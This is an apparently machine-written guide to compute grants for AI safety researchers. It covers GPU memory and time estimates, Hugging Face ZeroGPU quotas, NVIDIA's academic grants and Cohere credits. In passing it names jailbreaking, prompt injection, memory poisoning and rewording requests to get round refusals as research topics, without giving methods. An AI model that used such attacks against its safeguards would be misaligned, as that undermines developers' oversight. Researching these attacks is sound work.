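# Vendor compute grants for independent and academic AI safety researchers

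## Working out what a safety experiment needs

A compute grant is computing power, or credit to buy it, that a company or public body gives to a researcher. The scarce part is usually the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many of a neural network's multiplications at once. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and demonstrations of them, the chip designer NVIDIA and the language-model developer Cohere all run such programs. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it, seek these grants when they work at a university or on their own, without a company's hardware.

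### Why outside researchers look for donated computing

In the early 2010s academic labs built about 65% of the largest machine-learning models of their day. By the early 2020s their share was about 10%. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues calculated these figures in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) from 650 notable models, counting as large the quarter that used the most computation for their time. They worried that if only companies can afford to work with the most influential models, fewer outsiders can examine them. They wanted publicly funded computing to favour research on safety, security and interpretability (the study of how a network arrives at its outputs). The gap remained in 2024, when industry produced nearly 90% of notable models and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia (Allen and Taufer, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, 2026).

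The figures people still quote on academics' access to computing come from a small April 2024 survey, reported in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). The survey circulated for three weeks by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, and 50 researchers at 35 institutions answered, most of them PhD students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Those with more access could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. About 66% rated their satisfaction with their computing cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing, which means renting machines in a company's data centres by the hour.

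The survey's fifty volunteers, recruited from social media, are not a representative sample, and hardware has changed since then. Allen and Taufer still relied on the survey in November 2026 for both the four-GPU figure and the lack of cloud budgets. Two studies of published papers support the four-GPU figure. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a median of four GPUs in accepted papers on large pretrained models from 2022 to 2024. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) searched 13,921 language-processing papers and put the median for 2025 at 1,248 trillion operations a second, or about four NVIDIA A100 chips. Both medians are based on the minority of papers that disclose their hardware.

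It is less clear whether computing is the main constraint on research. More than 500 AI researchers surveyed for *Resource Democratization* expressed more concern about talent and data than about computing. Chen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in a paper's reported GPU capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in its citation percentile. Some researchers do lack the hardware they need, such as a GPU large enough to hold their model, but these findings are a reason to work out what a particular experiment needs before asking for as many GPUs as possible.

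### What a grant can consist of

The smallest form of help is shared GPU time, where a provider lends a GPU from a pool for seconds or minutes, under a quota. Larger awards are measured in GPU hours, so running eight GPUs for one hour uses eight GPU hours. An award of hours on a shared, usually publicly funded cluster is called a supercomputer allocation. A vendor may instead ship the hardware itself, in which case the researcher has no time limit or quota but must find a machine, electricity and cooling for it.

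API credit is prepaid use of a company's models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a researcher's program send text to a model and receive a reply. The credit usually gives no access to the model's internals. Researchers can spend cloud credit with only one cloud provider, on rented GPUs and other services. Cash is more flexible because it can pay for GPUs wherever they are cheapest. "Funder-provided compute" means either money to rent GPUs or time on a cluster, offered by an organisation that funds safety research.

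Most academic programs provide credits or allocations. *After the Award* (2026), a study of academic access to frontier AI, lists API credits from OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs for outside researchers, Google Cloud credits through Stanford University, and allocations from the National AI Research Resource Pilot, a US public program.

### Which experiments need a GPU

A researcher who only tests a model's answers needs no GPU. API credit is enough to measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, or whether rewording a request gets round the refusal. For a closed model, whose developer keeps the parameters private, the API is often the only access available. The work can still be expensive. In July 2026, safety testers faced benchmarks that were becoming too costly to build and often shared a single rate-limited connection with other testers, according to Axios' *The people testing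 AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

An experiment needs a GPU when it reads or changes the model's internals. Some researchers read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output, to see, for instance, whether they differ when the model's answer is false. Others alter the activations and watch how the output changes. Others fine-tune the model, training it further on new data so that its parameters (the learned numbers, also called weights) change. All of this normally requires an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and a GPU with enough memory to hold it.

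Hosted services can remove the need for hardware, so they are worth checking before applying for it. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research computing project, keeps open-weight models loaded on shared GPUs. The researcher writes code that reads or changes activations, and the NNsight software package sends it to run where the model is already loaded (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). NDIF gives out access keys for free. Its models include the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, whose weights would otherwise fill eleven 80 GB cards (NDIF, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*). For fine-tuning, the AI company Thinking Machines was offering safety researchers up to $50,000 in August 2026, as credit for Tinker, its service for training open-weight models over an API (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*).

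### Will the model fit?

GPU memory (VRAM) is the memory on the processor itself, and it limits how large a model the GPU can hold. The weights take up:

parameters × bytes per parameter

At 16 bits, the usual precision, each parameter takes 2 bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB. Running the model needs up to 20% more memory, according to *Transformer Math 101* (2023), a guide from the open research group EleutherAI. That brings the total to about 19 GB, which fits on a 24 GB desktop card. A larger model may not fit on a card, however fast the card is. The project described in *What Broke & Why* (2026) moved from 40 GB to 80 GB cards partly because a 30-billion-parameter model, at about 62 GB, fits on a single card only at the larger size.

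Full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, needs far more. The standard training algorithm, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter, and the usual mix of 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic calls for a second copy of the weights. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SlideDP*, break the total down like this:

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Working weight (16-bit) | 2 |
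| Gradient, the signal for how to adjust the weight (16-bit) | 2 |
| Master copy of the weight (32-bit) | 4 |
| Adam's two running averages (32-bit) | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 GB before activations, which is more than one 80 GB card can hold. Two cards are enough if the training software shards this data, storing 64 GB on each card and leaving 16 GB free. With 32-bit gradients, *ChunkFT* (2026) counts 18 bytes per parameter, which would leave only 8 GB free on each card.

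The activations have to fit in the remaining memory. By EleutherAI's formulas, one text of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) produces about 31 GB of activations in a model with 32 layers, 32 attention heads and a width of 4,096, which are common dimensions at this size. Training software can discard most activations and recompute them when needed. This reduces the memory they take up to about half a gigabyte but requires up to a third more computation. On two cards, it is nearly unavoidable.

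An experiment may need only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. *ChunkFT* reports that on a 7-billion-parameter model, LoRA used 14 GB of memory with one text per step and 65 GB with 64, while ordinary full fine-tuning ran out of memory even with one text per step. LoRA therefore fits on a single card, but a study of whether a safeguard survives full retraining cannot rely on LoRA alone. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model in full on four RTX 4090 desktop cards by keeping most of the training state in the host computer's ordinary memory, which places much heavier demands on the host.

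### How long will it run?

Running a model takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, because the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, adds another 4 per parameter per token. Dividing the number of operations by the GPU's speed in operations per second gives the time in seconds.

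An estimate of GPU time should use the speed a GPU sustains in practice, which is lower than the peak on its data sheet. NVIDIA's H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16 bits, and the two examples below assume 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones, about 40% of that. At least one safety project has reached this speed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which studied whether filtering hazardous biology out of the training data makes a model's safeguards harder to remove, trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens in about 15,632 GPU hours. By the training formula, that is 2.3 × 10²² operations, or 4.0 × 10¹⁴ a second on each H100. The project had 128 H100s and a $476,000 computing contract for its pretraining runs, and it used some faster 8-bit arithmetic, so the same speed would be a good result for a small team.

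Pilot A records the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model while it reads 10 million tokens.

- Operations: 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 1.6 × 10¹⁷
- Time: 1.6 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 400 seconds, or about 7 minutes on one GPU

Disk space is the bigger worry here. At 4,096 16-bit numbers per token, the activations of a single layer come to 82 GB.

In Study B, a researcher fully fine-tunes the same model 60 times, on 100 million tokens each time. They might do this to compare twelve training recipes, repeating each five times to tell real differences from chance.

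- Operations per run: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸
- Time per run: 4.8 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 12,000 seconds, or 3.3 GPU hours
- All 60 runs: about 200 GPU hours

Each run needs at least two 80 GB cards at once, so the study takes 100 hours, or just over four days, on one pair of cards. It couldn't run on a grant of 200 GPU hours that allowed only one card at a time. The type of card also matters, because some cards do more computation in an hour than others. EleutherAI expects about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from an A100, and at that speed Study B takes about 670 GPU hours.

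Pilot A's seven-minute figure applies only to reading text, which a GPU can process in bulk. Generating text is much slower because a model writes one token after another. In *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026), one model on a single H100 produced 5,694 tokens a second with efficient software, at about 10% of the chip's peak, and 53 a second with a plain implementation. Generating 10 million tokens would take about half an hour at the first rate and 52 hours at the second.

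### Adding a margin

Both totals assume efficient code that works the first time. Khandelwal and colleagues found that training with default settings took six times as long as data-sheet speeds implied. Study B would take 81 GPU hours at data-sheet speed, so the same slowdown would raise that to about 485. Even carefully optimised code may not reach 40% of peak speed. The training runs in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reached 21% on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips after optimisation. At 21% on H100s, Study B would take about 385 GPU hours.

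Measuring how long a run will take is better than guessing. Khandelwal and colleagues double the batch size until the GPU runs out of memory, run one warm-up step, time three more passes and updates, and use the result to estimate the time for the full run. Testing every combination of memory-saving settings this way took them about two hours on average, and the best combination trained 4.3 times faster than the defaults. For Study B, two hours of testing on two cards would use four GPU hours, or 2% of the request.

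Failed runs and debugging add to the compute a study needs. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with what their authors said privately, and in 46% of cases the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported, partly for experiments they left out. This doesn't give an exact percentage to add, but an extra 50% seems fair once a timing test has confirmed the speed, which brings the request for Study B to 300 GPU hours. Without the test, 500 would be safer.

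Those 300 hours would cost between about $450 and $2,100 at the H100 prices in IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which ranged from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour when the firm updated the page on October 11, 2026. Researchers who can afford this may still be unable to find a free GPU. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, on-demand GPU capacity of every type was sold out in early 2026, and the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

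## Using Hugging Face's shared GPUs and demo grants

Hugging Face lends GPUs for free in two ways, both through Spaces, which are small web applications on its site, usually demonstrations of a model. ZeroGPU is a pool of shared GPUs that anyone can use, up to a daily quota. A community GPU grant is upgraded hardware that staff assign to one Space on request.

### How ZeroGPU works

A ZeroGPU Space holds a GPU only while it is computing, whereas an ordinary GPU Space keeps its GPU even when nobody is using it. The developer adds the line `@spaces.GPU` (a decorator) above each Python function that needs a GPU. When a visitor triggers that function, ZeroGPU assigns a GPU from the shared pool, or queues the request until one is free. The GPU returns to the pool when the function finishes.

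The program should load its model at startup, outside the decorated functions. It has no GPU yet, but ZeroGPU imitates one so that ordinary loading code works. Loading the model inside a decorated function is much less efficient, according to Hugging Face's documentation, *Spaces ZeroGPU*, which is also the source of the August 2026 terms below.

By default, a function gets half of an NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, with 48 GB of memory. Requesting the whole card, with 96 GB, uses up quota twice as fast and usually means a longer wait. If a model needs 20% more memory than its weights take up, half a card can hold a 16-bit model of up to about 20 billion parameters, and a whole card can hold one of up to about 40 billion.

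ZeroGPU works only with Gradio, a Python library for building web interfaces, and requires version 2.8 or later of PyTorch, a deep-learning library. It does not support `torch.compile`, which speeds up a model by compiling it into optimised code while the program runs, but developers can compile the model in advance. Functions can run for up to 60 seconds by default, and developers can set a different limit, which can depend on the input.

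The daily quota depends on the visitor's account, and so does the number of ZeroGPU Spaces the account can host:

| Account | GPU time per day | Queue priority | ZeroGPU Spaces it can host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not logged in | 2 minutes | Low | None |
| Free | 5 minutes | Medium | 2 |
| PRO (paid) | 40 minutes | Highest | 10 |
| Team member | 40 minutes | Highest | 50 per organisation |
| Enterprise member | 60 minutes | Highest | 50 per organisation |

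A free account can host Spaces only if it is more than 30 days old and has a verified email address. A visitor's GPU quota resets 24 hours after they first use it, and unused minutes do not carry over.

These terms have changed several times. ZeroGPU ran on NVIDIA's H200 in 2025 and early 2026, and as late as April 2026 the quotas were 3.5 minutes for free accounts and 25 for PRO. Hugging Face then moved to the RTX Pro 6000, which has less memory, and raised the quotas partly to compensate. Users reported in *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 instead of H200 for ZeroGPU* that the switch broke Spaces that used large models or older versions of PyTorch. In July 2026, a nonprofit reported in *Gradio SDK now marked as “Paid” when creating a new Space* that new free accounts could no longer create ordinary Gradio Spaces. More changes are possible, because NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face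 for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform and that users would not have to run their work on NVIDIA hardware.

### Does the quota count time reserved or time used?

Forum answers conflict on whether ZeroGPU quota is based on reserved time or actual use. In *It seems use 60 sec GPU quota instead of real time usage?*, an April 2026 thread, a user asked why three images had exhausted a free account's quota. One person replied that ZeroGPU counts reserved time, so each image uses 60 seconds of quota by default, however quickly it finishes. The documentation suggests that quota is based on actual use. In its example for the whole card, a task with an "effective" duration of 45 seconds consumes 90 seconds of quota, double the time used.

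The two answers describe different moments in the same call. In *Getting quota exceeded even though requested seconds is less than what's left*, jc28735250 watched the quota bar while running a function that requested 35 seconds and used 26. The bar rose to 1.2 minutes during the call, then fell to 0.8. A reply, apparently from Hugging Face staff, said this was normal because ZeroGPU holds the requested time at the start and adjusts it to the actual usage afterwards. Both figures are about twice what one would expect, probably because Hugging Face now moves a Space to a whole card if it doesn't fit on half of one.

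A call therefore uses up quota only for the time it runs, but it can start only if the full requested time is still available. Suppose a demonstration takes five seconds per run and a visitor who hasn't logged in has two minutes. At the default 60-second request, the visitor gets about 13 runs before less than 60 seconds remain. If the author lowers the request to 10 seconds, the visitor gets about 23. Shorter requests also move up the queue. Failed calls may be an exception. Another user in the same thread lost about half the held time whenever no GPU was available, and staff promised to look into it separately.

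### What failure looks like

Visitors are most often refused because a Space requests more GPU time than they have left, as in *You have exceeded your free GPU quota (60s requested vs. 53s left)*. They have to wait for the quota to reset, unless the Space's author can lower the requested duration.

The quota message sometimes doesn't match the time left on the account. In 2025 a PRO subscriber who had used 3.8 of 25 minutes got the message "90s requested vs. 14s left", followed by advice to create a free account (*Issue with ZeroGPU Quota on Hugging Face Pro Account*). That advice suggests the Space has not recognised the login and is applying the quota for anonymous visitors. StephenGenusa, another PRO user, had the same problem in January 2025, and copying the Space to his own account didn't help. He was told that the cause was a bug fixed in Gradio 5.12, and that copying a Space never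 raises the quota because the quota belongs to the visitor.

The problem came back in 2026. In *ZeroGPU quota shows 0s left despite active Pro subscription*, rapportAX had used one of 25 minutes but was refused every time. Replies suggested checking the browser's cookie settings, or the request headers if a script was calling the Space. It is worth trying the Space's normal page on Hugging Face while logged in before changing any code, since custom web pages and scripts can fail to pass on the visitor's identity.

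In April 2026 Hugging Face limited free accounts to three runs a day, on top of the limit on minutes. For a while, people who reached the cap saw the ordinary quota message with "0s left" (*Free Account ZeroGPU Quota Issue*). The August documentation lists only the limit on minutes. A researcher who plans to have colleagues try a demonstration from free accounts should test it from one first.

### What fits in the quota

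PRO cost $9 a month in April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Subscribe to Pro*. Forty minutes a day comes to 20 GPU hours over a 30-day month, or 45 cents an hour for someone who uses all of it. Those hours are on half a card, so a researcher who needs the whole card gets 10 hours a month.

Pilot A, which records an 8-billion-parameter model's activations over 10 million tokens, fits within one day of PRO quota. It would take about seven minutes on an H100, and 27 minutes on half an RTX Pro 6000 even if that ran at only a quarter of the H100's speed. A free account would need about six days.

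The researcher would have to split the work into short calls. In March 2024 a member of the ZeroGPU team said in *Zero-GPU Quota etc* that a single call could request at most five minutes, but users have since had 300-second requests rejected as an "illegal duration". Two minutes, which the documentation uses as an example, is safer. At the slower speed, Pilot A would take 14 two-minute calls, which a script could make one after another using the researcher's access token. Each call would produce about 6 GB of activations from one layer. The full 82 GB would not fit on a Space's default 50 GB of temporary disk, so the script would have to copy the results elsewhere as it ran.

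Study B, the set of 60 full fine-tuning runs, can't run on ZeroGPU. Each run lasts 3.3 GPU hours and needs 128 GB of GPU memory before activations, more than a whole RTX Pro 6000 has. Even without those limits, 200 GPU hours at 40 minutes a day would take 300 days, assuming half an RTX Pro 6000 is as fast as an H100. *Day 5｜Colab 額度不夠啦！* (微微探索中, 2026), a Taiwanese student's comparison of free GPUs for a speech project, also describes ZeroGPU as suitable for demonstrations and light testing but not for long fine-tuning. Kaggle, a data-science site owned by Google, offered about 30 free GPU hours a week at the time, in sessions of up to nine hours.

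ZeroGPU is a good way to let other people try a result. A researcher could host a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, and let visitors type in statements to see whether the probe flags the false ones. Visitors could also adjust how strongly a steering method alters the activations and see how the model's answers change. Reviewers can use the demo without installing anything, and each uses their own quota rather than the researcher's.

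Anyone can read and copy the code of a public Space. PRO subscribers can make a Space "protected", which hides the code but leaves the application open to everyone. The web address still contains the account name, so a paper under anonymous review needs an account that doesn't identify its authors.

### Community GPU grants

ZeroGPU doesn't suit a demonstration that needs a framework other than Gradio or a GPU that is always ready. In these cases, the researcher can ask for a community GPU grant. According to Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* (July 2026), the researcher builds the Space first, then applies through a link in its Settings tab. Gradio and Docker Spaces now require a paid plan, except for the two ZeroGPU Spaces that a free account can host, so an applicant without PRO will normally have to start with one of those.

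The application appears as a public discussion on the Space's page, and staff answer there. In *Apply for community grant*, rxtan asked for a GPU to demonstrate a model that answers questions about long videos. The model came from a paper due to appear at CVPR 2024, a computer-vision conference. rxtan explained what the paper did, who the demonstration was for and why it needed a GPU. Staff assigned a small A10G, a card with 24 GB of memory. At the July 2026 price of $1.00 an hour, running that card continuously would cost $720 a month.

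Other outcomes are harder to trace. In 2025, two academics, dorienh and keshavbhandari, each posted a request for the same Space, and one also asked for storage. Hugging Face later listed the Space as running on ZeroGPU, but that doesn't establish that staff approved either request. Hugging Face's instructions don't give an acceptance rate or a time limit for decisions. A few public threads aren't enough to estimate either, so it would be unwise to let a paper's deadline depend on a grant.

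A grant applies to one Space, and the researcher can't move it to another project or use it for a training run. In *Unable to select Free grant that was given*, kolibril13 asked why a granted T4 card was no longer available. The staff member who had awarded it replied that grants are "meant for functioning demos, not for providing resources for development". The Space had stopped working after a few weeks because its author had not specified exact versions of its software packages, and staff withdrew the card. Specifying exact versions at the start is an easy way to avoid this.

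Only Hugging Face staff can change how long a granted Space stays awake without visitors, and an owner who switches to another type of hardware can't switch back without their help. A Space can also lose its GPU without the owner doing anything. martintomov (2024), in *Error "Only Hugging Face team members can update the sleep time*, reported that a Space had dropped to an ordinary processor two months after receiving its grant, and that he could not restore the GPU himself. A researcher presenting a Space at a conference should check it a few days before, to leave time to contact staff.

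People who want to train a model have to find compute elsewhere. In *GPU Grant for LLM*, someone asked about a grant for training and got a link to the Spaces grants, along with advice that Google Colab, Lightning.ai or Kaggle would probably be easier.

### Paying for longer runs on the same site

Since April 2026, PRO users have been able to buy ZeroGPU time beyond their quota at $1 for 10 minutes, as announced in Hugging Face's *ZeroGPU overquota* (2026). This is convenient for finishing a small test, but it comes to $6 an hour for half a card. Hugging Face rents out whole cards for less, either attached to a Space or through Jobs, a service that runs a researcher's program without a web application. The Jobs prices below come from Hugging Face's *Pricing and Billing*.

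| Hardware | GPU memory | Price per hour | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an RTX Pro 6000, extra ZeroGPU time | 48 GB | $6.00 | August 2026 |
| A100, paid Space | 80 GB | $2.50 | July 2026 |
| RTX Pro 6000, Jobs | 96 GB | $2.75 | August 2026 |
| H200, Jobs | 141 GB | $5.00 | August 2026 |

A paid Space can run indefinitely, so forgetting to pause one on an A100 would cost $1,800 over 30 days. Jobs are safer for experiments because they end when the program does, and Hugging Face bills them by the minute. They also stop after 30 minutes by default, which would cut off each of Study B's runs unless the researcher set a longer limit.

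Jobs require credit in the account. PRO includes $2 of credit a month (Hugging Face's *Inference Providers documentation*), enough for 48 minutes on an A100. Individuals can pay only by credit card, and in July 2026 the site did not accept cards issued in India (Hugging Face's *Billing*). Organisations can have the charges added to an Amazon Web Services bill or, since November 2026, a Google Cloud bill (Alhadad, Cistac and colleagues, 2026, *Pay for Hugging Face Hub with your Google Cloud Account*).

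For Study B, the H200 is the better choice despite its higher hourly price. It computes about as fast as an H100, and one card has enough memory for a run if the software recomputes activations. With a 50% margin, the study would take 300 GPU hours on H200s and cost $1,500. On A100s, it would take about 1,000 GPU hours with the same margin and cost $2,500. Each run would also need two A100s, which Jobs offers only singly or in groups of four or eight. A small cash grant could cover either bill.

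## Applying to NVIDIA for GPU hours and to Cohere Labs for API credits

NVIDIA's Academic Grant Program gave university researchers far more GPU time than Hugging Face does, but it stopped taking applications in June 2026. The last deadline was June 30, but ivorysj reported in *Academic research grant portal closed early?* that the portal was already shut at 9:50 that morning. An NVIDIA moderator replied that the program had "shut down early" and gave no reason. NVIDIA's *Academic Grant Program* page still listed the program as closed in August. The terms below come from the final rounds, which are the best guide to what a new round might require. Cohere Labs, the research arm of Cohere, accepts applications all year, but only for API credit.

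University grant listings can be out of date. Vanderbilt University's *NVIDIA Academic Grant Program* listing gives a registration deadline of October 1, 2026, three months after NVIDIA closed the portal. NVIDIA announces new rounds to members of its Developer Program, so joining is a more reliable way to hear about them.

### Who could apply to NVIDIA

NVIDIA's *Call for Proposals* on inference and agents, dated March 2026, limited applications to full-time faculty at accredited institutions that award research doctorates. Postdocs and graduate students needed a faculty member to submit for them. These rules excluded lecturers at colleges without PhD students, staff at nonprofit labs and anyone working alone. An independent researcher could at best have joined a professor's project, and even that would have been awkward because NVIDIA's *Proposal Template* had space for two collaborators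 and required the name of each one's university.

The principal investigator, who submits the proposal and is responsible for the award, could send one proposal per quarter and win one award per calendar year. According to an April 2026 copy of NVIDIA's FAQ on Granted AI, a grant search site, the quarterly limit covered a whole research group, so students in a large lab may have had to compete for it. NVIDIA also counted awards by the expected decision date, so a proposal sent in November 2025, for a decision in March 2026, would have used up the investigator's award for 2026.

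NVIDIA took about three months after the end of each quarter to decide on applications, so someone who applied in early January could wait until June. Oregon State University's *NVIDIA Academic Grant Program* notice listed September as the expected decision month for the June 30, 2025 deadline.

### What a full award provided

NVIDIA's March 2026 calls offered up to 30,000 hours on H100s with 80 GB of memory, or the equivalent. Researchers could use no more than eight GPUs at once. Renting that much time would cost about $45,000 to $209,000 at October 2026 prices. The inference call also offered up to two DGX Sparks, small desktop AI computers. The *Call for Proposals* on training offered only GPU hours.

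Unused hours expired six months after the award, which made a full award hard to use up. Eight GPUs running day and night for six months provide:

8 GPUs × 24 hours × 182.5 days = 35,040 GPU hours

To use 30,000 GPU hours, a team would have to keep all eight GPUs busy 86% of the time. If it spent the first 30 days installing software and moving data, it could use at most about 29,300 GPU hours in the time left.

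Few fine-tuning studies need that much. Study B's 200 GPU hours are 0.7% of a full award, and eight GPUs could finish the study in 25 hours by handling four runs at a time. The award was better suited to training a model from scratch. Training the model in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, would use just over half of a full award and take 81 days on eight GPUs.

The eight-GPU limit also restricted model size. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total. At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning of a 40-billion-parameter model would use all of it before storing any activations, unless the software moved some data to the host computer's memory.

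Descriptions from before March 2026 give different figures. The October 2025 template set a maximum of 32,000 A100 hours. If an H100 does about 3.3 times as much useful work per hour as an A100, the later offer of 30,000 H100 hours provided about three times as much compute. NVIDIA declined proposals that exceeded the maximum in the relevant call, so copying 32,000 from the template into a 2026 proposal would have led to rejection. University summaries vary even more. Technion's *NVIDIA Academic Grant Program* notice from late 2025 lists A100s with 40 GB of memory, and Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *AI Academic Grant Program provided by NVIDIA* guide limits the proposal to three pages, although NVIDIA allowed four.

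### Which call suited safety research

Applicants had to choose a call, and NVIDIA declined projects that did not fit it. The inference call had a theme for safety, security and privacy, which covered "model alignment techniques and architectural innovations" that make models and agents more trustworthy. Most of NVIDIA's examples were attacks, including jailbreaking (getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse), prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an agent will read) and memory poisoning (planting false information in what an agent stores for later). Other themes in the call covered explainability and hallucinations.

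In the training call, NVIDIA mentioned safety mainly in connection with decentralised and federated learning, where several machines or organisations train a model together. It also invited benchmarks that expose models' failure modes. Study B consists almost entirely of training, but the training call's fine-tuning theme was about improving performance on particular tasks, subjects and languages. If the study aimed to find out which training recipe leaves a model's safeguards intact, it would fit better under the inference call's safety theme.

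### The four-page proposal

NVIDIA declined proposals that departed from its template, which specified even the font size and margins. According to Granted AI's copy, reviewers looked at whether applicants understood NVIDIA's technology, had a workable timeline and had justified the computing they requested. A novel use could also help a proposal. Safety researchers, who are used to arguing for the importance of their question, had to devote much of this proposal to engineering.

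NVIDIA required a month-by-month timeline showing milestones, expected publications or code, and when the project would use the GPUs. The timeline had to start from the date when NVIDIA expected to release the hours, months after the application. Applicants also had to state whether the project depended on other grants.

NVIDIA required a calculation of GPU hours for each stage. Here is what that could look like for a larger version of Study B, which repeats the 60 runs on one of NVIDIA's own models of the same size:

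| Stage | Month | Calculation | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing tests | 1 | 2 models × 2 hours × 2 GPUs | 8 |
| Fine-tuning the original model | 2 | 60 runs × 3.3 | 200 |
| Fine-tuning the NVIDIA model | 3 | 60 runs × 3.3 | 200 |
| Generating test answers | 4 | 120 models × 1 million tokens, at 5,700 tokens a second | 6 |
| Failed runs and debugging | 1–4 | 50% of the above | 207 |
| Total | | | 621 |

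The total is about 2% of the maximum. The row for test answers is the least certain. Without efficient software, that stage alone could take 629 hours, more than the whole budget, so the timing tests should include generation as well as training.

Applicants also had to describe the size, type and location of their data, and any confidential or personal content in it. NVIDIA did not allow data that requires a non-disclosure agreement, which would exclude, for example, records of real attacks on a chatbot that its developer had shared in confidence. A project built on such records would need another source of computing or a public dataset.

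Storage could run out before GPU time did. The template allowed up to 32 TB. Saving activations from all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model in Pilot A takes about 262 KB per token, so 122 million tokens would fill the space. An H100 can process that many in about 80 minutes. A researcher planning this kind of study would have to save activations from only some layers or tokens, or process and delete them as they are generated.

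In a section on cloud readiness, applicants had to say what their team would do first with a GPU server. The servers ran Ubuntu Linux, and NVIDIA would not set up experiments for anyone. Applicants also had to describe their experience of importing data, installing packages, running code from the command line, using containers (which bundle a program with the software it needs) and backing up results in case the server disappeared. A small pilot on a rented GPU would let them answer most of this truthfully and would also provide the timings for the table.

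Applicants who wanted a physical machine had to explain why cloud computing would not work. A rule that data must stay on campus would be an acceptable reason, but convenience probably would not.

NVIDIA did not give feedback on individual proposals, but it listed common reasons for declining them: missing details, failure to follow the instructions, a poor match with the topic and lack of experience with its technology. Lack of experience did not necessarily rule out an applicant, because the template let newcomers explain how they would learn to use the technology.

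### Did the study have to use NVIDIA's models?

Both calls required projects that use AI models to include NVIDIA's models "wherever possible". For a language-model study, that would usually mean Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open-weight models. All other projects had to use NVIDIA's software extensively. The program page, as copied on Granted AI, was less strict, and applicants could meet the requirement with NVIDIA's models "and/or" its software.

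NVIDIA did not define "wherever possible", but it must have allowed researchers to study other developers' models too. The training call invited benchmarks for "NVIDIA Nemotron and other foundation models", and building those benchmarks would require testing the other models.

A study that makes a general claim could easily have met the condition. If a probe is supposed to detect false statements in language models in general, Nemotron is one more model to test it on. Repeating Study B on a Nemotron model adds 200 GPU hours before any margin, which is little compared with the award. It also takes the researcher's time, but a result that holds in two model families is more convincing than one that holds in only one.

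A study of one particular model is harder to adapt. Someone investigating why fine-tuning weakens Llama's safeguards cannot replace Llama with Nemotron, because Llama is the subject. The applicant could reasonably argue that substitution is impossible and offer Nemotron as a comparison. A project like *Deep Ignorance* depends on controlling everything the model reads in training, so it could not start from a pretrained Nemotron. It would more naturally use NVIDIA's software, such as Megatron-Core, to train its own model.

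It isn't clear how strictly reviewers applied the rule, and without feedback a rejected applicant could not tell whether the choice of model was the reason. The safest approach was to include Nemotron wherever it made scientific sense and briefly justify every other model. It would also be fair to tell readers of the resulting paper about this grant condition, since it may explain why Nemotron is in the sample.

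The other obligations were light. NVIDIA described awards as unrestricted gifts and claimed no intellectual property. It asked recipients to acknowledge its support and to report their publications, code and talks. Failing to report could count against a later application. Neither call gave NVIDIA a right to see results before publication.

### What NVIDIA still offers

In October 2026 NVIDIA pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. According to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026), the recipients include BOLD (a lab led by Oxford), SOFAIR (a project led by University College London) and Imperial College London. UK cloud companies will provide the computing, but EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reported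 that the companies' names and terms were not yet settled. Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026), in Imperial's student newspaper, noted that the college had not revealed which projects or departments would benefit.

Press reports mention no open call, so for now researchers probably have to go through someone at one of these institutions. NVIDIA announced a $1 billion plan for US science the same month, but *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* (Lilly, 2026) describes it as centred on national laboratories.

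PhD students can also seek NVIDIA's Graduate Fellowship, which pays up to $60,000 and requires a summer internship. The student's faculty adviser must nominate them, and the research must advance accelerated computing or its applications, so many safety projects would not qualify.

### Cohere's Catalyst Grants

A Catalyst Grant is API credit, so it can pay only for studies of the outputs of Cohere's models. Cohere Labs' *Catalyst Grant Program* page gives no standard amount. Grantees who use up their credit can write to ask for more.

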